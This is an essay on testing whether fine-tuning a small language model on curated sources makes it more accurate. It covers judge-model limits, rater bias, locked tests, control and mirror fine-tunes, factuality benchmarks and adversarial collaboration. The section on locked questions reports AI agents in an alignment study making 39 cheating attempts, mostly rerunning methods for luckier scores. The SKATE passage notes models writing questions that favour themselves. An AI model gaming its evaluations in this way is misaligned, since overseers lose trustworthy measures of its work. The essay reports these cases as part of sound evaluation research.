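They prove that if the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the model's answers, ρ² can't exceed one half. The multiplier is then at most 2, however many answers the judge marks, so the team's 200 labels are worth at most 400. The judge can therefore save at most half of the expert marking.

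For a model that gets 80% of its answers right, 200 expert labels alone give a 95% margin of error of about 5.5 points. With the maximum help from the judge, the margin falls to 3.9 points. In earlier studies that Dorner and colleagues cite, the gain in effective sample size rarely exceeded 50%. A 50% gain would make the 200 labels as precise as 300 and the margin about 4.5 points, which is too wide to confirm most of the small improvements that fine-tuning produces.

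The proof assumes that every answer is either right or wrong, that the experts mark a random sample, and that the final estimate has no systematic bias. It also assumes that the judge is no better than the model, which may be false when a curator fine-tunes a small model and uses a leading one as the judge. In an extension of the proof, a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model can multiply the value of the experts' labels by at most 4. In practice, even when GPT-4 judged the weaker Llama 3 70B on a broad knowledge test, the multiplier stayed below 2. It exceeded 2 only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

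Without expert labels, a weak judge can even reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and marks other models by whether they agree with it. One model gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and another gets the same 80 right plus 15 more. The judge gives the first model 95 and the second 85, because on the 20 questions it gets wrong, it marks correct answers as wrong and wrong answers as correct.

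| | Truly right | Judge marks right |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 85 | 95 |
| Second model | 95 | 85 |

A model loses a point every time it corrects one of the judge's mistakes. This is an extreme case, but Dorner and colleagues saw a similar distortion when they used Llama 3 70B, itself 79% accurate, to rank the ten best models on a real test.

A team can also have its experts write reference answers instead of marking a model's responses. This makes the judge's task much easier than the model's, so the limit of 2 no longer applies to the marking. The test still has the margin of error of a 200-question test, but the team can use the same answers to mark the base model and later checkpoints, without asking the experts to mark each model's responses.

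In some subjects, nobody has to write the answers. In Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown's *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (2025), six models set each other questions about what a piece of code would print, and running the code gave the answer. Even the weaker models could write questions that reliably distinguished between stronger ones. But the models could also write questions that favored themselves, so an indisputable answer key doesn't make the choice of questions fair.

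### Brie and its two sets of judges

A small project shows how much a result can depend on the judges. In *Brie Llama 3.2 3B*, the researcher closestfriend describes writing 1,213 examples of philosophy and creative prose with help from models including Claude and ChatGPT, then using them to fine-tune several small models, all called Brie. Judge models compared each Brie with its base model on 57 prompts, without knowing which was which.

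In 2025, a pool of Claude judges preferred the version of Brie built on Qwen 2.5 3B in 91.2% of comparisons. In 2026, a panel of four judges from three companies preferred it in 78.9%. For the version built on Llama, the average fell from 80.7% to 64.7%, although the 2026 judges read the same answers. One of them, Gemini 3 Pro, chose Brie 32 times out of 57, a result that could easily occur by chance.

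The model card attributes the drop to tougher judges. That is doubtful, because the judges only had to choose the better of two answers, and a tougher judge should be harder on both. The judges probably favored different kinds of answers. Preference leakage doesn't explain the drop well either. Claude and ChatGPT helped write the training data, but the largest drop, from 84.2% to 56.1%, was between two Google models, and no Google model helped write the data.

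closestfriend deserves credit for making both sets of results public. In both, the judges scored creativity, coherence, depth, engagement and quality, not factual accuracy. The project's wider tests included only three factual prompts, and the judges preferred the Qwen version's answer on one of them.

### Raters who approved of wrong answers

People, like models, can make the mistake of judging by style. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned open-weight models on conversations with ChatGPT. About 70 crowd workers then compared the fine-tunes' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model wrote which. They rated about 70% of the fine-tunes' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

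The fine-tunes had learned to follow instructions and to write in ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style. But on Natural Questions, a test of facts from Wikipedia, they were no more accurate than their base models and sometimes less. In one example, a fine-tune explained the difference between two machine-learning methods in the same format as ChatGPT, with an introduction and a numbered list, but the explanation was completely wrong. GPT-4's ratings as the judge followed the same pattern as the crowd workers' ratings.

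Training on 6,000 examples written to resemble Natural Questions substantially raised accuracy on that test. This suggests that fine-tuning can teach facts, but that the raters' approval was not a good way to find out whether it had.

Hiding the models' names was still worthwhile because it prevents a curator from giving the new checkpoint the benefit of the doubt, and shuffling the answers prevents raters from favouring whichever comes first. Neither step hides a distinctive style. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify which of three student models had written an answer, and it was right 82.4% of the time. A curator who has read hundreds of a model's answers might recognise its style too. Extracting the factual claims and having raters check each one separately would remove most of the style.

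Hiding the names also doesn't give raters knowledge they lack. Someone who doesn't know whether soy affects testosterone can't mark an answer about it without looking it up. Even specialists often disagree about which answer is better. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, two language researchers compared 400 pairs of answers without knowing their source and gave the same verdict on only 66.5%. People can also share errors, just as models do. If ten friends have read the same books and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they count as fewer than two independent votes under the formula for panels.

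*How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* warns that people who correct a judge model's verdicts may also slip into approving whatever the model decided. If this happened with the 200 expert labels, the experts would seem to agree with the judge and the correction would be too small. The experts should mark the answers before seeing the judge's verdicts.

Raters' standards can also change as they grade. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shreya Shankar and colleagues watched nine professionals use a tool that suggested grading criteria and asked them to grade a model's outputs. The participants added new criteria and reinterpreted existing ones along the way. The researchers call this "criteria drift" and argue that people can't fully decide on their criteria before seeing some outputs.

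Criteria drift could easily make a model appear to improve when it hasn't. A curator who marks one checkpoint in March and the next in June may have become more lenient in between, or more sympathetic to what the model says. Written criteria help if the raters try them on a practice batch, revise them, and then keep them fixed. The raters should mark both checkpoints' answers together in random order, so that any remaining change in their standards affects both equally. If they have to change the criteria anyway, they should mark everything again.

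## Which tests could show a small team that it was wrong?

A test can show a team that it was wrong only if a model that hasn't improved would probably fail it. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls such a test severe, and argues in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018) that passing a test supports a claim only if the test would probably have exposed the claim's flaws. A test is therefore more useful the more likely an unimproved model is to fail it, as long as an improved model would usually pass.

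A rising score in a closed evaluation loop does not meet this standard, but six other checks are harder to pass by accident. They catch different errors, so a team learns more from running several than from repeating one.

| Check | Main cost | Error it can expose | Tried on fine-tuned models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions an outsider writes and locks before training | Weeks of the outsider's time | Questions and answers that suit the curator | Yes, in research |
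| Control fine-tune on neutral text | A second training run | Gains that come from practice or format | Close variants, in medicine |
| Mirror fine-tune on an opponent's sources | Another run and a willing opponent | A method that raises anybody's score | Only in part |
| Questions whose answers appear after training | Months of waiting | Memorised answers and a biased key | Yes, for forecasting |
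| Known errors in the trusted sources | Days of searching | Errors learned along with facts | Only proposed |
| Public tests of factual accuracy | A little computing time | Lost general knowledge and more guessing | Yes, with older tests |

### Questions locked before training

Someone outside the team writes the questions and answers, and a second person checks them by answering the questions without seeing the answers, as happened with SimpleQA. If each question takes 15 minutes to write and 10 to answer, 400 questions take about 170 hours.

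Before training starts, the team runs the finished file of test questions and answers through a hash function, a free program that turns it into a short code, and publishes the code. Changing one letter of an answer would change the code, so outsiders can later confirm that nobody adjusted the key. The code doesn't prove that the trainer never saw the questions, so the person who wrote them should keep the file away from the trainer. Publishing the code also doesn't correct errors already in the key.

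The team can also commit to its methods before seeing any results. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, Anthropic, August 2026), AI agents fine-tuned small open-weight models to reduce ten faults, such as flattering users or giving in to pressure to lie. Each agent described its method before training, and the system locked that description before any results came in. The agents tried to raise scores on three to five benchmarks per fault without seeing the test questions, and the researchers hid one more benchmark entirely. On that hidden benchmark, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model for all ten faults.

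The researchers then used the hidden benchmark to choose which methods to examine further, so they needed a fresh test for the chosen ones. They used a different kind of test, in which another model invented new scenarios and talked with the fine-tuned model for up to five turns. They didn't use the results to select methods. The fine-tuned models still did better than their base models in almost every comparison. Practice with a benchmark's format can't easily explain a gain that also appears in open conversation. But when the agents tuned a model on only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise, which is a bad sign for a curator who relies on a single home-made test.

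The study measured behaviour more than factual knowledge, but two of its problems apply to any small team. To catch damage to general abilities, Chen and colleagues used tests of 200 to 300 questions, which could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, but every model still passed. The researchers also caught 39 attempts at cheating. In 26 of them, an agent reran the same method in the hope of a luckier score, as a team does when it repeats a locked test after a disappointing result.

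### A control and a mirror

A control fine-tune shows how much of a gain would have happened without the chosen sources. The team trains a second copy of the base model on neutral text, such as encyclopaedia articles about geology. It keeps everything else the same, including the amount of text, the format, the settings, and the number of checkpoints to choose from, then runs the same tests on both copies.

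A control is worth a second run because the medical models did almost as well after training on the wrong specialty. But it can't show whether the answer key is right. Training on geology would probably do little for a model's score on the AHA test, while training on Neo's errors would raise it.

A mirror fine-tune tests the whole procedure. The curator finds someone who disagrees about the subject, and this opponent chooses their own sources and writes their own test. The opponent has to choose, because a curator would be tempted to pick weak sources for the other side. The team trains one copy of the base model on each collection and gives both copies both tests, plus a set of locked questions that neither person wrote. The figures below are invented:

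| Model | Curator's test | Opponent's test | Locked questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 45% | 55% | 60% |
| Trained on the curator's sources | 70% | 38% | 61% |
| Trained on the opponent's sources | 31% | 80% | 62% |

Each person's model gained 25 points on that person's own test. If the curator takes this as proof of accuracy, the opponent can too, even where their answers contradict each other. The curator would need another reason to think that only one of the gains is real. The locked questions could provide one, but the two models' scores on them are too close to tell apart unless the test is very long.

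No curator seems to have published a full mirror test. The closest is David Rozado's *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), which fine-tuned separate copies of an OpenAI model on left-leaning and right-leaning text. Each copy's answers to political questionnaires moved in the intended direction. The questionnaires measured opinions, so the experiment shows how easily the same method can serve opposite sides, but not which side's model was more factually accurate.

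### Questions nobody can answer yet

A team can also ask about events that haven't happened when training ends. Public registries list clinical trials that are under way, so a curator who believes in a supplement could ask whether a large trial of it will find a benefit. Both the fine-tune and its base model give a probability, and the team stores the answers until the results come out. It can then calculate each model's Brier score, where lower is better:

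Brier score = average of (probability given − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A model that predicts an 80% chance of a benefit scores 0.04 if the trial finds a benefit and 0.64 if it doesn't.

A small team could test its model on questions about future events. Because the answers don't exist yet, nobody can have put them into the training data, and the person who writes the questions can't slant the answer key. The team does need to agree beforehand on what result would count as a benefit and who will report it. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), Halawi, Zhang and colleagues tested a forecasting system built around a fine-tuned GPT-4 this way, with questions from after the model's training data ended. They wanted to measure forecasting skill, but the same method could test a curator's sources.

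Trials run late, and 50 forecasts can reveal only a large difference between two models. Forecasting skill is also different from factual accuracy. A model that predicts failure for every trial might score well whether or not it has the facts right, so the questions should cover treatments that are likely to work as well as doubtful ones.

### Mistakes in the trusted sources

Every large library contains errors, and a curator can find some of them before training. Retraction Watch keeps a free database of retracted papers, which the team can compare with the works its sources cite. The team can then ask the base model and the fine-tuned model about any matches. A team whose sources praise ivermectin could ask about the withdrawn preprint by Elgazzar and colleagues. One whose sources dismiss cheap covid-19 drugs could ask about a 2020 *Lancet* paper that linked hydroxychloroquine to more deaths,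 which the journal retracted within two weeks. A curator who sees retraction as censorship can instead use mistakes that trusted authors corrected in later editions of their work.

The team should choose the questions from the sources alone, before seeing how either model answers. Suppose there are 50 questions, and the fine-tuned model repeats 14 of the sources' errors that the base model avoided, but avoids 2 that the base model made. If training had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about 0.4% of the time. Even with a short list of questions, the team can therefore detect that a model has learned its sources' mistakes along with their facts.

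This check is severe because experiments have shown that fine-tuning can implant false claims quite easily. Passing it is still limited evidence of accuracy, since a model may have learned errors that nobody has discovered.

### Questions meant to trip the model

An audit published in *BMJ Open* in April 2026 is a good example of deliberately looking for failures. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, researchers tested Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok in February 2025. They asked each chatbot ten questions on each of five topics (cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance), worded to push it toward misinformation or bad advice. They decided in advance to count an answer as problematic if it could plausibly lead an ordinary reader to an ineffective treatment, or to harm, if followed without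 professional guidance.

CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports that two experts in each field rated the chatbots' answers. They judged 49.6% of the 250 answers problematic, including 19.6% that were highly problematic. The chatbots declined only two questions. They did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition, which gives some support to a curator who distrusts their dietary advice.

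Of the 49 highly problematic answers, 40 were to open-ended prompts. A yes-or-no test like AHA could miss most such failures, because a model can answer yes or no correctly and still recommend something dangerous.

The audit is weak evidence about current chatbots because it tested much older ones, and its researchers acknowledge that adversarial questions may have made problematic answers look more common than they are in ordinary use. Those limits matter less to a team comparing a fine-tune with its base model, because both models answer the same questions. Someone who rejects the curator's views should write the questions, since that person will have a better idea of where the sources might mislead a model. Fifty questions put to two models produce 100 answers. At five minutes per answer, two experts would each need about eight hours to rate them all.

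### Three public tests

Public tests cost little to run, and people outside the team have already written the answers. Three recent tests count wrong answers separately from refusals, so they can show whether fine-tuning added to a model's knowledge or only made it guess more often.

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) describe a cleaned version of SimpleQA with 1,000 questions in *SimpleQA Verified*. They removed many near-duplicates, including most of 119 questions about when Colombian towns were founded. They later dropped 145 of the remaining 1,218 questions because the answers were ambiguous or the sources conflicted. That is 12%, well above the original estimate that 3% of SimpleQA's questions were faulty. Part of the difference may come from choosing hard questions, since models are also marked wrong when the official answer is wrong.

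The grading rules also affect the score. When Haas and colleagues began accepting a reasonable range for numerical answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose by 1.9 points, as much as some fine-tunes gain over their base models. A team therefore needs to grade the fine-tuned model and its base model in the same way, with web search turned off because it makes the test almost trivial.

A test's instructions can hide how often a model would decline to answer. The research group Epoch AI has told models to guess on *SimpleQA Verified* since 27 August 2026, according to its page on the test. Before that, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. The new instruction cut average refusals from 15% to under 1%, which makes it easier to compare what models know but impossible to see whether they admit ignorance. A team should run the test without that instruction, or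 both ways.

AA-Omniscience takes the opposite approach and tells models to answer only if they are confident. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, wrote 6,000 difficult questions with the help of an automated agent, covering law, health, business and other professional fields. The main score is

net score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

A partly right answer or a refusal scores 0. A model that refuses everything therefore scores 0 overall, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models in the original study. The test also gives a hallucination rate, which is wrong answers as a share of all responses that weren't fully right.

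In late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a net score of 67 and 79% of its answers right, so it must have been wrong on about 12% of the questions, more than half of those it didn't get fully right. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but LFM3-1.7B, with under 2 billion parameters, has a rate of only 8%. Such a small model presumably gets a low rate by often declining to answer, so a low hallucination rate doesn't prove that a fine-tuned model can answer many questions correctly.

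Small teams can't see all the questions, but Artificial Analysis (2026) released a new public set in October. Across 86 models, average net scores on the public and private questions differed by 0.2 points. This is the most relevant of the three tests for a curator interested in medicine because it includes health questions.

The FACTS suite has separate tests for answering from memory, using web search, working from a document and understanding images. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes 2,104 memory questions, half of them public. In March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led the memory test with 78.9%, according to *AI Benchmark Digest* (The Aggregate Digest, 2026). The document test could also be useful, since Temiz found that earlier versions of Ostrich had become worse at processing text.

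The memory test can mislead anyone fine-tuning an open-weight model, because Cheng and colleagues kept only questions that five such models had all answered wrongly, according to a draft key. If a team's base model was one of the five, its score starts near zero, and almost any change to its answers can look like progress. A control fine-tune would reveal this, because its score would also rise.

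Human checkers also rejected FACTS questions when they found online sources on both sides, so the test leaves out many of the disputes curators care about most. It can show that a model has lost ordinary knowledge, but not whether a curator is right about soy.

### A plan for three people and 400 questions

Suppose a team has a trainer, a keeper and a marker. The trainer picks the sources and trains the models. The keeper finds an outsider to write 400 questions and makes sure the trainer never sees them. The marker may share the trainer's views, but takes no part in training. The work then has four steps:

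1. Before training, the marker reads the answer key and removes any answer they dispute. The outsider replaces those questions, and the keeper publishes the hash of the final file along with the rule for discarding a version.
2. The trainer makes a fine-tune and a control, using separate practice questions to choose checkpoints and find a suitable prompt for each model.
3. The keeper runs the base model, the fine-tune and the control on the locked questions once.
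4. The marker grades the shuffled answers as right, wrong or declined, without knowing which model gave them.

The team then makes a paired comparison between the fine-tune and the base model. If exactly one of them is right on 60 questions, a split of 39 to 21 is the smallest win that passes an exact test at the 5% level. It amounts to a gain of 18 questions out of 400, or 4.5 points. A split of 38 to 22 just misses, with a p-value of 0.052. The required gain depends on how many questions the two models differ on:

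| Questions on which the models differ | Smallest winning split | Gain on 400 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 21 to 9 | 3.0 points |
| 60 | 39 to 21 | 4.5 points |
| 100 | 61 to 39 | 5.5 points |

If the fine-tune and its base differ on 60 of the 400 questions, a fine-tune that is no better than its base would win by 39 to 21 or more only 1.4% of the time. A fine-tune with a true advantage of 4.5 points would do so a little over half the time, and one with an advantage of 7.5 points about 97% of the time. A pass is therefore strong evidence of improvement on questions like these, but a failure may only mean that the gain was too small for 400 questions to detect.

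The team should keep the base model unless the new version earns its place. It should discard the new version if any of these is true:

- It doesn't beat the base model by the required split.
- It gives more wrong answers than the base model, even if it also gives more right ones.
- It repeats more of the sources' known errors, by a margin that passes the same exact test.
- It loses more than the team's preset limit on the retest of facts the base model already knew.

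The rule about wrong answers catches a version that wins the paired comparison only by guessing more often.

The team can decide whether to keep a version without the control, but it should credit the chosen sources only if the fine-tune also beats the control by the required split.

Once the trainer has seen the results, the 400 questions can't serve as a locked test again, so the next release needs new ones. Even with new questions every time, a team that tests ten versions with no real improvement has about a 13% chance that at least one will win by the required split, so it should publish the failures along with the pass.

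## What can count as an outside check when the curator distrusts mainstream sources?

An outside check can persuade a curator only if the curator accepts its answer key. Many curators distrust the universities, health agencies and newspapers behind most public answer keys, so a poor score on SimpleQA may not change their minds. Their distrust is partly justified, and much more so for some kinds of question than for others.

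### The case against mainstream answer keys

A base model learns to predict text, so it is likely to repeat a claim that appears often in its training data, whether or not the claim is true. The Gospel Coalition's *AI Christian Benchmark*, published by an American evangelical organisation in 2025, says that language models mistake "the common for the true and the frequent for the valid". It adds that most of the training text is Western, secular and recent.

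Public tests depend on many of the same sources. If an encyclopaedia contains an error that the base model has learned, a test built from that encyclopaedia will mark the error correct.

Experts have also been wrong about subjects that curators care about. In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised parents to keep peanuts away from high-risk children until the age of three. Du Toit and colleagues tested the opposite advice in a trial of 640 infants, reported in 2015. About 17% of the children who avoided peanuts had a peanut allergy at age five, compared with 3% of those who ate them regularly. A model that repeated the official advice would have passed a test written in 2000 but misled parents.

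These are good reasons to doubt an answer key that rests on expert opinion alone, but weaker reasons to doubt one that rests on large trials, since a trial run by mainstream researchers showed that the peanut advice was wrong. The Gospel Coalition itself cites Galileo, who disagreed with most astronomers of his time. But his observations of Venus ruled out Ptolemy's ancient model of the heavens, and Jesuit astronomers in Rome confirmed those observations with their own telescopes.

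The complaint about frequency also applies to the curator's library, since fine-tuning on it only changes which claims the model has seen most often.

### A political lean from training on facts

Some experimental evidence supports the curators' suspicion of supposedly neutral data. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models of three sizes to prefer true statements to false ones. Reward models score answers so that developers can train another model to produce the high-scoring ones. The four datasets were TruthfulQA, claims drawn from Wikipedia, science questions, and 4,000 obvious facts and falsehoods written by language models.

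Each reward model then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic. The left-leaning statements had the higher average score in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, and the gap was usually wider for larger models. It was widest on subjects such as climate, energy and labour unions. On taxes and the death penalty, the right-leaning statements scored higher.

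Political content in the training data doesn't easily explain this left lean, because Fulay and colleagues found very little and removed it before training. They also checked whether true statements merely shared a writing style with left-leaning ones. A simple model that used only short runs of words showed a similar lean when trained on the machine-written facts, but not consistently when trained on the other three datasets. They did not determine the cause.

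Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that a model trained to be honest and harmless must lean left, partly because accepting the scientific consensus on climate or vaccines puts it closer to the left's position. That might explain the result on climate, but it explains the one on labour unions much less well, since there is no scientific consensus on whether unions are good. It also doesn't explain why the lean reversed on taxes.

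The reward models may also have inherited part of their political lean from their base models. Fulay and colleagues built all 12 on the Pythia family of base models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found that reward models trained on identical data differ in their values if their base models differ. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a reward model built on Gemma scored "Love" highest, while one built on Llama scored "Freedom" highest. Christian and colleagues didn't measure political lean, so inheritance is only a possible explanation.

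Other researchers disagree about when the lean enters a model. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) cites work by Ceron and colleagues that found mostly left-leaning material in both early and late training data. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared three models before and after training to follow instructions, and attributed most of the partisan pattern to that later training. The effect of size has more support. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) also found a stronger left-wing lean in larger models on a German voting-advice test.

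A curator can fairly conclude from Fulay and colleagues' work that training on facts may change a model's politics, but not that the facts were wrong. This can happen even when a dataset's answer key is correct, so it makes sense to measure political lean and factual accuracy separately.

### When a tradition sets the standard

Curators have the strongest case for using their own sources as the check when the subject is religious teaching. A church can state what it teaches without a university's approval, so a test of how well a model represents that teaching can reasonably use the church's own answer key.

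For the AI Christian Benchmark, seven Christian scholars graded seven AI systems on seven questions people often type into Google. A score of 65 or more meant an answer broadly matched the Nicene Creed, a fourth-century statement of belief that most churches share. A score of 80 or more meant it also matched The Gospel Coalition's founding documents and other Protestant confessions, so a faithful Catholic answer could lose marks.

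Some of the questions are about doctrine, such as "What is the gospel?", and others are about history, such as "Was Jesus a real person?" Almost all historians of the period agree that Jesus was real. Meta's Llama usually began its answer by calling his existence a matter of ongoing scholarly debate, so a secular historian would probably have marked it down too.

The question "Did Jesus rise from the dead?" combines history and doctrine. DeepSeek R1 did best on it, answering that believers consider the resurrection a fact and that many scholars consider it highly probable. The first claim accurately describes Christian belief, but the second depends heavily on which scholars one counts. The benchmark combines everything into a single score for "theological reliability", so a reader can't tell how much of it reflects history and how much doctrine.

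The Gospel Coalition also notes that every system could get a perfect score if the prompt asked for answers consistent with the Nicene Creed. The low scores therefore reflect the models' default viewpoint when the prompt didn't specify one, rather than a lack of information about Christian teaching. A curator who wants to change that default may need only a better prompt.

Gloo, a technology company that serves churches, has written a Christian benchmark and trained models on Christian material. It reports that these models beat others by more than 30 points on its measure of faith. This is reasonable evidence that the models express a Christian worldview more consistently, but not that they are more accurate about history or medicine.

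Religious traditions can also share a standard. Researchers from Baptist, Latter-day Saint, Catholic and Jewish universities built the AllFaith Benchmark. According to Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026), they surveyed 1,125 American adults about when an answer to a personal or ethical question should mention religion. The survey gave them a standard that no single tradition had set, though it measures what Americans expect, not which religion is true.

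### Fact, forecast, value and doctrine

A curator and a critic can avoid many arguments by sorting the test questions before they discuss the answers.

| Kind of question | Example | What could settle it | Force of the objection to mainstream keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | Does eating peanuts in infancy make peanut allergy less likely? | Trials and measurements | Strong if the key rests on opinion, weak if anyone can inspect the data |
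| Forecast | Will bitcoin trade above $100,000 at the end of 2027? | The event itself | Very weak |
| Value | Should parents be free to refuse a vaccine for their child? | No answer key | Decisive |
| Doctrine | Is Jesus the Son of God? | A tradition's own authorities, for its members | Decisive within that tradition |

Many questions mix facts and values and need to be split first. Whether a vaccine prevents measles is a question of fact, while whether parents may refuse it is a question of values. "What does the Nicene Creed say about Jesus?" is also a factual question, and an atheist can grade the answer. The sorting has failed if a curator moves a medical claim into the value or doctrine group because the trial results contradicted the curator's view. Both sides should agree on the groups before they see any model's answers.

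### Why a bad key doesn't make its rival a good one

Suppose the experts are wrong on 10 of every 100 yes-or-no questions. A curator who rejected their answers to 20 questions chosen at random would correct about 2 mistakes and add about 18. To produce a more accurate answer key than the experts, the curator would have to be right in at least 11 of the 20 rejections. A list of past expert errors can't show that the curator would do this, because it doesn't identify which of today's answers are wrong.

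Both answers can also be wrong when a test offers only two. *A Benchmark for Measuring Epistemological Integrity in Large Language Models* (Max P. B., 2026) presents a home-made test of whether models defer too much to institutions. One question is about research that reconstructed speech from a phone's motion sensors. The model must call this either a laboratory curiosity with no real-world application or a loophole for stealing "sub-vocal thought". The second is the accepted answer. A careful model might reject both, since the sensors can pose a privacy risk without reading anyone's thoughts.

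### Alston's circle and the second witness

A determined curator can still reply that everyone eventually reasons in a circle, since even trials depend on instruments that people trust because of earlier observations.

The philosopher William Alston sets out the argument behind that reply in *Epistemic Circularity* (1986). He calls a source of belief "basic" if every otherwise convincing argument for its reliability has to use premises from the same source. Eyesight is a good example. If you report seeing a goldfinch outside the window, I can check by looking myself or setting up a camera, but somebody has to look at the photographs. Alston thinks memory and reasoning are probably basic too, although he says he hasn't proved that any source is.

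He doesn't conclude that knowledge is impossible. If eyesight is in fact reliable, people can have good reason to believe what they see without first proving that it is reliable. They can even use those beliefs to support the claim that it is. But this argument can't persuade someone who doubts the source. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Thomas Reid, who thought it would be ridiculous to find out whether a man is honest by asking him.

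This limit affects both sides. A critic can't convince a curator with an answer key from institutions the curator rejects, and the curator can't convince the critic with the AHA score. But an answer key isn't a basic source like eyesight, so both sides can check it against something else.

Alston later argued that using one basic source of belief to support another only makes the circle wider. That may be true, but a wider circle gives errors more chances to show up, so even a partly independent check is useful.

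For example, two people say a car ran a red light. Each is right 80% of the time, and before hearing them you thought the light was equally likely to be red or green.

| How the second witness knows | Odds that the light was red | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Saw it separately, from another corner | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Repeats the first witness half the time | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| Read the same report as the first witness | 4 to 1 | 80% |

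If two witnesses got their information from the same report, the second adds nothing, because any mistake in the report would mislead them both. A witness who only sometimes copies the other still adds some evidence. To judge how independent two sources are, it helps to ask what single mistake or motive could make both wrong.

The ivermectin trials are a fairly good outside check because they had different funders. Private charities paid for TOGETHER in Brazil, the American government paid for ACTIV-6, and the British government paid for PRINCIPLE. A curator can still suspect that the trials share a bias, but one drug company's influence wouldn't explain why none of them found that ivermectin reduced hospital admissions.

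### Procedures both sides can accept beforehand

If each side distrusts the other's answer key, they can try to agree on a procedure before either knows the result. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted a version of this called adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree design a study together.

In *Adversarial Collaboration*, Kahneman describes trying adversarial collaboration with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman. They would agree that a certain result would count against one of them, but when that result arrived, the loser would quickly explain why it fitted their theory after all. Under a protocol he later published, both sides therefore accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and each may propose one more.

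Kahneman's own collaborations rarely produced a winner. In a study of regret with Tom Gilovich and Vicki Medvec, both sides turned out to be partly wrong. Gary Klein admired expert intuition far more than Kahneman did, and the two took six or seven years to write a joint paper. They agreed on three conditions for trusting an expert's intuition, but neither changed his basic attitude to experts.

*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) reports on surveys and interviews with 29 participants in 13 adversarial collaborations. About 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% said they hadn't, and the rest gave more complicated answers. Nobody said the results favoured their opponent's view over their own. Even so, 27 of the 29 said they would do it again, and none thought the work was worse than their other research. These figures are probably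 too favourable, because nobody who had abandoned a project responded.

A later project by Martel and colleagues (2024) is a good model for agreeing on primary data. The researchers disagreed about whether reminding people to think about accuracy improves what Republicans share online, but they agreed to analyse the same 21 experiments, with 27,828 participants, in 70 different ways. The results partly supported each side, because the reminders helped Republicans in all 70 analyses, but in half of them the effect was significantly stronger for Democrats.

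Raw data also lets outsiders check a claim without trusting an institution. Jack Lawrence, a student in London, helped expose the ivermectin preprint from Elgazzar and colleagues by examining its patient records. Most of the recorded deaths were dated before the study's stated start date. A curator can check a mainstream trial the same way if its data is available.

A curator and a critic could apply these methods to a set of 50 disputed claims about herbs. They would choose the trials or measurements to use, write down what each of them expects to find, and list the flaws that would disqualify a result, all before anyone tests the model. A curator who thinks a trial's dose was too low, for example, should say so then. Participants in Isch and colleagues' study recommend a neutral arbiter whom both sides trust, and written agreements to settle later disputes.

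When a claim has no data that both sides accept, they can test it with dated predictions, which require them to trust only the sources that will report the outcome.

### When no common test can be agreed

Even if the two sides reject each other's evidence completely, they can still publish their disagreement in a useful form. Kahneman told Big Think that opponents can write up a result "in two voices", stating what they agree on and then giving their separate interpretations.

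A test can do the same. Suppose the curator and the critic each write an answer key for the same 400 yes-or-no questions, and their keys agree on 310. These figures are invented:

| | Base model | Fine-tune |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 310 agreed questions | 248 | 236 |
| Matches the curator on the 90 disputed questions | 27 | 72 |
| Total right by the curator's key | 275 | 308 |
| Total right by the critic's key | 311 | 254 |

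The fine-tuned model gained 33 right answers when scored with the curator's key and lost 57 when scored with the critic's. Neither side will accept the other's total, but both have to accept that the model got 12 fewer of the agreed questions right after fine-tuning. If a longer test shows that this loss wasn't luck, the curator has found real damage without conceding any disputed point.

If the dispute remains unresolved, a maker can still honestly claim that the model agrees with a named set of sources more often than its base model does. The claim should come with the questions, the answer key, both models' scores and any drop in accuracy on undisputed facts. A religious group can say that its model answers from a particular tradition, and The Gospel Coalition recommends that models tell users this and offer them other perspectives.

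On the July 2026 Ostrich card, Temiz suggests that people use the model to "get another opinion" on health and says that it doesn't always tell the truth. The evidence supports both statements. Temiz also promises that truth seekers can find "more truth" there, but a score of 71% on his own test can't support that.
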